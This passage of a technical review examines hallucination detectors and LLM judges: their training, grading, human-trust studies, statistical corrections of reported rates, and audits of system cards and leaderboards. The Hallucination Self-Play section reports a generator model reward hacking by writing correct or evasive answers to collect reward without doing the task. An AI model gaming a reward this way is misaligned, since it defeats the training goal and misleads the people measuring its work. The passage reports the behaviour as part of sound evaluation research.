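| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |

FaithLens scored about 30 points higher than the untrained Llama 3.1 8B and 2 points higher than its teacher, DeepSeek. Its 0.3-point lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to matter, because a score near 86% on 1,200 examples has a standard error of about one point, and GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the 12 tasks. The difference in cost is much clearer, although FaithLens's figure assumes a rented processor at $0.80 an hour. A company that checked only a few answers a day would pay mostly for idle time.

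The large models in the table had no solved examples in their prompts. Adding some raised GPT-4o's score to 82.5 and OpenAI's o1's from 76.8 to 85.1. Si and colleagues don't report this test for GPT-5.2, which might overtake FaithLens with examples. Splitting each claim into smaller facts before checking it raised FaithLens's score by only 0.2 points and made the check two to four times as expensive.

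The next table shows what happened when the researchers left out parts of the training.

| Version | Macro F1 | Explanation grade |
|---|---|---|
| Full FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| No filters | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| No label filter | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| No explanation filter | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| No diversity filter | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| No fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | 83.4 | 88.1 |
| No reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
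| No explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |

Without any filters, the model had three times as many fine-tuning examples but scored 5 points lower. The explanation filter and the explanation reward raised the grades for explanations by 6 to 7 points but had little effect on the verdicts.

Another experiment suggests that the explanation contributes less to the verdict than the reasoning before it. A version fine-tuned to write only the explanation and the answer scored 75.8 before any reinforcement learning, while a version that also wrote the reasoning scored 82.6. FaithLens may therefore reach its verdict before it starts the explanation, so the explanation could leave out what determined the verdict.

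### How Si and colleagues graded the explanations

GPT-4.1 graded each explanation from 1 to 5 for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, and the researchers converted the grades to percentages. GPT-4o's explanations averaged 84.1%, FaithLens's 90.4% and GPT-5.2's 94.4%. When GPT-5 mini graded the explanations instead, FaithLens's average stayed the same.

The graders saw only explanations of correct verdicts, so the quality of FaithLens's explanations is unknown when its verdict is wrong, which is when a persuasive explanation does the most harm. As a result of the same restriction, each model's average comes from a different set of examples, which favours models that answer only the easy ones correctly. None of the three criteria covers whether the explanation is faithful to the document.

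Three students also compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples, ten from each task. The majority decided each comparison.

| Criterion | FaithLens better | Tie | GPT-4o better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Helpfulness | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Readability | 15% | 63% | 23% |

The students were instructed to count details as informative even when the conclusion did not require them, which favours longer explanations. In one example, a claim states that both the Lanham Act and the FTC Act prohibit deceptive advertising, but the document never mentions the Lanham Act. OpenAI's o1 explained this in two sentences. FaithLens also listed several other laws that the document names. The list shows that the model found the relevant part of the text, but it makes the explanation longer.

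### Hallucination Self-Play

FENCE and FaithLens learned from fixed sets of claims, which become less useful as a detector improves. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, July 2026) instead trains a generator to write new errors that suit the detector's current ability. The generator and detector start as copies of the same small model and take turns training, with one fixed while the other learns.

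The detector first learns from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the hallucinated passages. It lists the passages it classifies as hallucinated, and an empty list means that it classifies the answer as faithful. One version writes its reasoning before the list. Its first examples of reasoning come from the untrained model, and the researchers kept those whose lists covered every passage that people had marked, even if they also included unmarked text.

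The generator receives a question and some documents and has to write a plausible wrong answer. The detector then judges that answer ten times. If it catches the error twice, the generator's reward is 0.8, and if it catches it eight times, the reward is 0.2. The reward is zero if the detector never catches the error, because the detector would learn little from it.

The generator learned two ways to earn this reward without doing the task. One was to write a correct answer. The detector usually accepted it but occasionally flagged it by mistake, which was enough for a high reward. Because the software labels everything from the generator as hallucinated, these answers would have trained the detector to flag correct text.

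Yang and colleagues therefore added a check that an answer contains a hallucination. It has to either leave out the known correct answer or name a person, place or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the documents. The generator then began to write evasive answers. One sample question asks when the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy died. An evasive answer identifies him as William Crookes and says he was active in the mid-19th century, but gives no year of death. This leaves out the correct answer, as the check requires, without stating anything false. Such answers now cost the generator a point:

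> reward = −1 if the answer is evasive or a refusal
>
> reward = 0 if it fails the hallucination check or the detector never catches it
>
> reward = 1 − (share of attempts in which the detector catches it) in all other cases

To test these safeguards, the researchers had the generator write 500 answers under each set of rules, and read ten from each.

| Version | Answers that earned a reward | Hallucinated answers among the ten read |
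|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards | 91 | 9 |
| No penalty for evasive answers | 277 | 7 |
| No hallucination check | 500 | 0 |

Without the hallucination check, the reward would have made training look like a complete success. The reported average reward was 1.0, but the formula allows at most 0.9 with ten attempts, so the researchers may have calculated it differently for this test. Ten answers is also a very small sample, so even with both safeguards, the true share of hallucinated answers could plausibly be as low as 56%.

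The detector receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. It trains on the generator's errors mixed with faithful answers from the untrained model. The researchers ran three rounds of training with Qwen2.5-7B and tested the detector on RAGTruth's three tasks.

| Detector that writes its reasoning | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 67.4 |
| After reinforcement learning on RAGTruth | 70.1 |
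| After one round of self-play | 72.9 |
| After two rounds | 73.8 |
| After three rounds | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o with reasoning, for comparison | 74.5 |

The version that gives no reasoning scored higher, with 78.9 after fine-tuning on RAGTruth's human labels and 80.5 after one round of self-play. The two versions were trained on different examples, so the comparison doesn't show that writing out the reasoning lowered the score.

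In a test with Qwen3-4B on LLM-AggreFact, the detector kept improving only when the generator kept learning too. Its macro F1 then rose from 82.5 to 83.8 and 84.4 over two rounds of self-play. With a fixed generator, the score rose to 83.3 in the first round but fell to 73.6 in the second. Yang and colleagues use FaithLens's average of 86.4 for comparison, but that figure includes HoVer. On the 11 LLM-AggreFact tasks alone, FaithLens averages 86.8.

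### What counts as a good critique

All three systems use the correct label as a stand-in for a good critique. FENCE's training kept a critique if it led the model that wrote it to the right label, while FaithLens earns a reward if its explanation leads another model to the right label. In Hallucination Self-Play, the reinforcement learning rewards only the verdict, so a correct verdict earns the reward whatever reasoning precedes it. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found that rewards of this kind made a judge's reasons match those of human experts less often. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) trains a small detector to explain errors in text about satellite and aerial images. Its rewards cover the format, the verdict, the type of error and brevity, but not whether the explanation is true.

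A critique can pass all of these tests despite containing a false statement, as long as its label is right. For example, Halu-J's critique of the Aegean claim reached the expected label but wrongly stated that four background passages confirmed it. GPT-4-Turbo's instructions for grading Halu-J's critiques included faithfulness to the evidence, but a language model may not grade that reliably.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three models as graders of a different kind of explanation, which tells people why a system denied their request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the graders rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings were barely higher for explanations whose advice would work. In a random pair of explanations, one with working advice and one without, the one with working advice would get the higher rating only 56% to 62% of the time, counting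 ties as half.

The graders did better when asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. The figure was then 97% for GPT-6 Luna and 92% for Gemma-4-31B, but 67% for Qwen3.8-27B. A grader of hallucination critiques might also do better with a narrow question, such as whether a quoted passage contradicts the claim, than with a general one about helpfulness.

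### Whether explanations follow the evidence

A critique can be accurate without giving the real reason for the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested for this by changing information that should not affect the verdict. They asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to compare pairs of summaries, most of which were paraphrases with the same content. The prompt labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software. In some runs, the researchers swapped the labels or left them out.

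The explanations changed with the labels even when the verdict stayed the same. The reported change was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. This is hard to take literally because, by the published formula, it would make two explanations of the same choice less alike than unrelated texts usually are.

When the judges first saw false labels and then learned the true ones, they changed their decision in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness and two other criteria first barely reduced these changes. The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when the judges wrote notes with quotations from the texts, could not change the notes later, and then scored the summaries from the notes alone.

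The two-step FACTS Grounding prompt, in which the judge sees only a sentence and the excerpt the judge quoted earlier, is similar. But Tapwal and colleagues tested comparisons of summaries and gave no confidence intervals, so the size of the benefit for hallucination judges is unknown.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect readers. They recruited 162 people to check answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had planted errors such as placing a Scottish study in Canada. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

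| Help available | Time per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column is calculated from the published acceptance rates and overall accuracy, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. People with explanations worked fastest and were just as confident as the others, but they missed more than half of the errors. They accepted nearly all the correct answers, so their overall accuracy was 81%, not significantly below the 86% of those with the full article. The harm was greatest for lists and summaries, which are harder to check than a single place or device.

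The design made the explanations more misleading than a judge's critiques would usually be. The researchers prompted the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer despite the prompt. A real judge would reject many of the wrong answers, and its critiques could help people see why.

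When a judge misses a hallucination, though, its critique supports the wrong answer, and the reader is in much the same position as these participants. Irons and colleagues suggest giving people several kinds of help at once, which for a hallucination judge could mean showing the relevant passages next to the critique. They did not test such a combination, so it is unclear whether people would read the passages once they had an explanation.

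## Judges in deployed systems and the rates they report

A company that runs a judge over thousands of outputs usually looks only at the share that the judge flags. The example judge from the first section, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, flags 16% of outputs when 10% contain hallucinations. If the company improves its system and the true rate falls to 4%, the judge flags 12.4% (2.8 points of hallucinations and 9.6 of false alarms). The reported rate therefore falls by less than a quarter, even though the true rate has fallen by 60%.

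This judge would report a hallucination rate of 10% for a system that never hallucinated. Its false alarms and misses cancel out at a true rate of 25%. Above that, misses outnumber false alarms, so a true rate of 50% is reported as 40%.

### Recovering the true rate

The judge flags hallucinated outputs at a rate equal to its sensitivity and sound ones at a rate of 1 − specificity. If t is the true rate and r the reported one:

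> r = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)
>
> r = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × t

Solving the second line for t gives the correction:

> t = (r + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, (0.16 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) is 0.06 ÷ 0.6, or 10%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

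*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to language model judges. The paper treats "correct" as the positive class, so its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, which this report calls specificity. In the paper's terms, the example judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and reports that 84% of answers are correct. The formula gives (0.84 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6, or 90% correct, which is the same result as before. Putting these sensitivity and specificity figures into the hallucination version without swapping them would give a hallucination rate of −23%.

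A corrected rate is uncertain because people have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labelled outputs. With hallucination as the positive class, Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance is:

> variance = [ r(1 − r) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ m₁ ] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here n is the number of outputs the judge reads, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and hallucinated outputs that people have labelled. With 1,000 outputs and 100 labelled examples of each kind, the corrected rate of 10% has a margin of almost 10 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 20%. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly for small samples.

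More than 80% of that variance comes from the specificity, because most outputs are sound and a small error in the false alarm rate affects all of them. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few outputs first, then dividing the remaining labels according to how the judge errs. In the example, their rule would assign about 150 of the 200 labels to sound outputs, which cuts the margin from 9.7 points to 8.4.

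In 10,000 simulated runs at each of 21 true rates, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except near the true rate at which the judge's errors cancel out. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, GPT-4.1-mini's raw verdicts gave biased win rates for all six models tested, and the correction removed most of the bias. The corrected intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

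### Whether the judge saves any labelling

People who label outputs to correct a judge's reported rate could also just count the hallucinations in those outputs. Suppose they label 200 outputs chosen at random, and the judge has read so many others that its reported rate of 16% has almost no sampling error. The table shows the 95% margin around the true rate of 10% for four ways of using the labels.

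| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Count the hallucinations that people found and ignore the judge | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±7.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight | ±3.6 points |

Prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's average error in the labelled sample from its reported rate. If the judge flagged 32 of the 200 outputs and people found 20 hallucinations, the judge's rate was 6 points too high, so the reported 16% becomes 10%. The tuned version starts from the human count and adds only part of the judge's information, here with a weight of 0.4. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

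For this mediocre judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction is worse than not using the judge at all. Lee and colleagues calculated that if sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true rate is 10%, both have to be above about 93% before the corrected judge is more precise than the human count. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough at any true rate, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

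One advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that old labels stay useful when the hallucination rate changes. Suppose the 200 labels come from an earlier version of the system, which had a true rate of 20% and a reported rate of 22%. The new version has a true rate of 10% and a reported rate of 16%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the old error of 2 points from 16% and get 14%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 10%, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

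### Comparing two systems

That condition often fails when the outputs come from two systems. For example, one may write longer answers, which gives the judge more sentences to flag by mistake. Suppose the judge catches 70% of the hallucinations from each system, but its specificity is 0.95 on the first and 0.90 on the second.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 4% |
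| Hallucinations caught | 7.0% | 2.8% |
| False alarms | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Reported rate | 11.5% | 12.4% |
| Corrected with each system's own specificity | 10% | 4% |
| Corrected with a specificity of 0.90 for both | 2.5% | 4% |

The worse system gets the better reported rate. Applying the same correction to both systems can't fix the ranking, because the formula subtracts one number from both rates and divides both results by another. The correction also widens the false lead from 0.9 points to 1.5.

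Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and two judges assessed whether the answers were correct. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead, with 95% intervals in brackets.

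| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, one correction for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate corrections | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

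Mistral Large was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, where its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's answers. The shared correction divided the raw gap of −12.7 points by 0.38, giving about −33, which nearly tripled a gap that already had the wrong sign. Correcting each model separately avoided a confident wrong conclusion but left intervals too wide to be useful. Only prediction-powered inference identified the better model, and it overstated the lead.

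On mathematics questions the two models were nearly tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead, and the judges' quality did not differ detectably between the models. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. A check for differences in judge quality can therefore miss a difference large enough to make the corrected comparison misleading. Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for each model and publishing both, along with the number of labels used to estimate them. Doing so loses much of the reduction in labeling that made a shared correction attractive.

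### A quality gate that flagged nothing

Most companies don't publish error rates for the judges in their products. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an exception, a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The paper compares the product's automatic checks with a human review of complete conversations. Software generated these conversations to test the deployed chatbot, and they included difficult orders by design, so the defects were probably more common and harder to spot than in ordinary use.

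In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the automatic checks had caught two. With only nine problems, the true share that the checks catch could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the checks flagged none. Some defects were hallucinations, such as an invented statistic or a cart item the customer had not ordered. Many were other kinds of failure, such as not placing an order after the customer had confirmed it.

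The product has a language model judge that scores each conversation and a separate gate that decides whether it passes. Nobody had connected them. The gate fails a conversation only if the chatbot crashes, doesn't reply or breaks a fixed rule, whatever score the judge gives, so the zero doesn't show that the judge found nothing. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the chatbot had not replied.

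The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The judge could score only three qualities: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's tone and personalising the service. It filed 113 of the 114 notes under tone.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects defects and that the system discards its findings. Their evidence that findings are discarded is much stronger than their evidence that the judge detects defects, because they did not check how many of its 125 notes were right. Two people independently read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, for a total of 16 different conversations (20%), while the judge wrote notes on 57%. Many of the notes could be false alarms, although the two sets of conversations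 may differ and each reader missed defects that the other caught. Connecting the notes to the gate without measuring their precision might block many sound conversations.

The Rogan-Gladen correction can't recover the true defect rate from the gate's figure of 0%. With r = 0, the numerator is specificity − 1, so the corrected rate is zero or negative even though people found 23 defects. If the gate never flags anything, its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the numerator and denominator are both zero and the corrected rate is undefined. Such a gate would report 0% whether 1% or 90% of conversations were defective, so the company could learn the true rate only by having people read conversations.

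If a gate flags at least some outputs, its flag rate can be corrected to estimate the true defect rate, but the estimate may depend heavily on a guess. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a gate that catches 20% of defects and flags 10% of conversations. The true rate is 50% if the gate never raises a false alarm, and 33% if its specificity is 0.95. They offer these figures only as an illustration, because they had not measured the specificity and their 20% estimate refers to recurring problems, not individual conversations.

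Some defects are also hard for a judge to see because they involve several messages. In one conversation, the customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart, then asks to confirm the order anyway. The final reply can look fine unless the judge compares it with the allergy and the items in the cart.

### Sorting the flags a second time

A judge that raises many false alarms can still be a useful first filter if a second judge reviews what it flags. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) used two judges this way to test a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The assistant runs offline on an Android device and answers from 87 medical guideline documents. It is a research prototype, and a planned field test did not take place, so its results come from benchmark questions.

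Ren first considered gpt-oss-120b, an open model that had come closest to physicians' ratings when scoring answers against medical rubrics. It failed validation for hallucination detection because it labelled refusals and incomplete answers as hallucinations. A judge that agrees well with experts on one task may need to be validated separately for another.

The method Ren chose starts with Lynx-70B, a larger version of the Lynx detector in *Reasoning's Razor*. Lynx checked 2,989 answers from each system against the guideline passages the system had received. GPT-5 then classified each answer Lynx had flagged. Contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations, while omissions and refusals did not.

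Ren reports a precision of 36% to 57% for Lynx, depending on the system and prompt. Precision calculated from the published counts is higher. For the assistant's model with its original prompt, GPT-5 confirmed 79 of Lynx's flags and attributed 90 to omissions or refusals, which gives a precision of 47%. Under other conditions, the range is 59% to 93%. This calculation excludes flags that GPT-5 could not classify, but Ren describes these as few, so the lower reported range may come from an earlier check.

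Reviewing only the answers that Lynx flagged removes false alarms but can't find the hallucinations it missed. To estimate the misses in each condition, Ren had GPT-5 read 50 of the answers that Lynx had passed and scaled up the result, which changed the estimates greatly.

| System and prompt | Flagged by Lynx and confirmed by GPT-5 | With estimated misses added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, the assistant's model, with the prompt used in the app | 3.3% | 23.1% |
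| Gemma 3n, the alternative, with the same prompt | 6.5% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, with the same prompt | 3.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B with a more detailed prompt | 1.0% | 96.0% |

A rise from 1% to 96% is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 50. The figures imply that GPT-5 found a hallucination in about 48 of the 50 answers that Lynx had passed. Ren rejects the higher estimates because they mostly reflect the length of the answers. Qwen writes long answers, and GPT-5 counts sound medical advice as unsupported if it is missing from the three passages supplied.

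But unsupported additions are hallucinations by Ren's own definition, and the lower figures are accurate only if Lynx caught nearly all of them. If GPT-5 applied that definition correctly, Lynx found about 1% of the hallucinated Qwen answers in the last row. If GPT-5 was too strict, its sorting of the flagged answers may also be wrong. The study has no human labels on a sample of passed answers, which would be needed to determine whether GPT-5 was too strict.

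Counting the misses partly affects the choice between the two small models. Ren writes that Gemma 4 then remains more faithful than Gemma 3n under every prompt. That is true for the prompt in the table, but the order reverses with the most detailed prompt, where the rates are 53.9% for Gemma 4 and 47.2% for Gemma 3n.

### One search system, three hallucination rates

Two judges can also produce very different rates even when both agree fairly well with people. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, put about 2,100 medical, economic and general questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked it to support its answers with YouTube videos. They collected 11,943 claims, each citing one video. Three judges compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date.

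The table shows how often each judge agreed with each of two human annotators, and the share of claims it rejected on general questions.

| Judge | Agreement with annotator 1 (102 claims) | Agreement with annotator 2 (101 claims) | Claims rejected, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 95.0% | 6.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80.4% | 90.1% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 94.1% | 18.7% |

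GPT-5.2's agreement differs by 11.7 points between the annotators, about 2.6 standard errors, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Differences between the annotators or between the claims could explain it, because the annotators labelled mostly different claims. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that annotator 1 accepted, which Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute to the model judging exaggeration more strictly.

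The same strictness explains most of the gap in the last column. About 60% of the claims that GPT-5.2 rejected on general questions were "overstated", meaning they exaggerated the scope or certainty of what the video said. Without that category its rate would be 7.4%, compared with 5.6% for Gemini and 5.8% for Grok. The rates that exclude overstatement are a better measure of how often the search system invents details, but someone checking medical advice might well want exaggerations included.

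Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the human labels gives an impossible rate of unsupported claims, −3%. Gemini 3 Flash caught all 46 claims that annotator 2 considered unsupported and wrongly rejected 5 of the 55 supported ones, which suggests a specificity of 91%. A judge with that specificity would reject about 9% of claims even if every one were supported, but Gemini rejected only 6%.

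The problem is the sample, which the researchers balanced so that Gemini had rejected half of the claims, although it rejected only a few percent of the full set. False alarms are therefore far more common in the sample than in ordinary use. The labels can still be used to estimate the true rate of unsupported claims. Annotator 2 agreed with 46 of Gemini's 51 rejections and with all 50 of its acceptances. If 90% of rejections are right, a reported rate of 6.0% includes 5.4 percentage points of claims that are actually unsupported. Finding no errors in 50 acceptances is compatible with up to about 6% of accepted claims being unsupported, so the true rate by annotator 2's standard could plausibly be between 5% and 11%.

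Missing evidence also affects the rates, because a claim may rest on something shown on screen that nobody says aloud. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos themselves for 997 claims, half of which had previously been judged unsupported. With the videos, it judged 62.6% of the claims supported, a net gain equal to about a quarter of the previously unsupported claims.

### How OpenAI checks its factuality graders

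AI companies publish hallucination rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had a language model with web access look for factual errors in answers to prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI calls such a judge a grader. The card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the results.

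| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column helps show whether a model lowered its error rate by producing very few claims. Both GPT-5 models made slightly fewer correct claims than their predecessors, but their major errors fell much more.

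To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently assess claims the grader had extracted. They agreed with it 75% of the time. Staff then examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had. The result is reasonable for a grader that can search the web, but the error rates in the table are still hard to interpret. Correcting them requires the grader's rates of both misses and false alarms, which can't be calculated from the 75% agreement alone. Staff also reviewed only the disagreements, so they couldn't catch claims that the grader and the people both got wrong, a limitation shared by the audits of human labels described earlier.

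The grader flagged only 4.5% of the claims from GPT-5 with reasoning, so it wrongly flagged at most 4.5% of them. False alarms could still have a large effect on the comparison with o3. If the grader caught 70% of errors and wrongly flagged 3% of correct claims from both models, the true error rates would be about 2% for GPT-5 and 14% for o3. The improvement would then be 85% instead of the 65% that OpenAI reports. The improvement could also be smaller than reported if false alarms were rarer on GPT-5's text than on o3's.

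For a second test, OpenAI used o3 as a grader to list the claims in each answer, check them in batches of ten with a web browser, and mark each as true, false or unsure. By this measure, GPT-5 with reasoning made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. The card's section on hallucinations includes no human check of this grader. If o3 graded its own writing more leniently, as other judges have done, the real improvement would be larger.

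Later cards used a different set of prompts. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tests the model on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that the absolute error rates on this test are much higher than in ordinary use. The section on hallucinations does not describe the grader or any check of it.

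Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy made a similar complaint in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). They said the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and leaves out even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't calculate a standard error.

The choice of conversations may also favour new models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, made this point about an earlier card with the same kind of test. If two models are equally accurate overall but fail on different questions, a test made from the first model's failures will make the second look better, even with a perfect grader. The set also contains only errors that users noticed, so it under-represents convincing errors.

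According to the same earlier card, GPT-5.5's claims on such conversations are 23% more likely to be correct than the older model's. Taken literally, this means at most about 81% of the older model's claims were correct, since 81% raised by 23% is about 100%. OpenAI could make these results much easier to use by having people label a random sample of claims from each model and publishing the grader's misses and false alarms separately.

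### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells search software, ranks models by how often they hallucinate when summarising documents. Its older leaderboard used the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, a small trained detector, to judge the summaries, and the leaderboard put more pairs of models in the wrong order than FaithJudge did. News reports still quoted its rates to as many as three decimal places. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* put GPT-5 at 1.4%, GPT-4o at 1.49% and o3-mini lower than both at 0.795%.

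A difference of 0.09 percentage points is far too small to support that headline. Even with a perfect judge, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size would require about 276,000 summaries from each model, or fewer if both models summarised the same documents and tended to fail on the same ones. A real detector also flags some accurate summaries. With a specificity of 99%, it would report a 1% hallucination rate for a model that never hallucinated, so most of GPT-5's 1.4% could be false alarms.

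Vectara's rate is the share of summaries that are unfaithful to a supplied document, while the 4.5% and 9.6% in OpenAI's chart are the shares of individual claims that are false. A model could therefore improve on one measure and get worse on the other.
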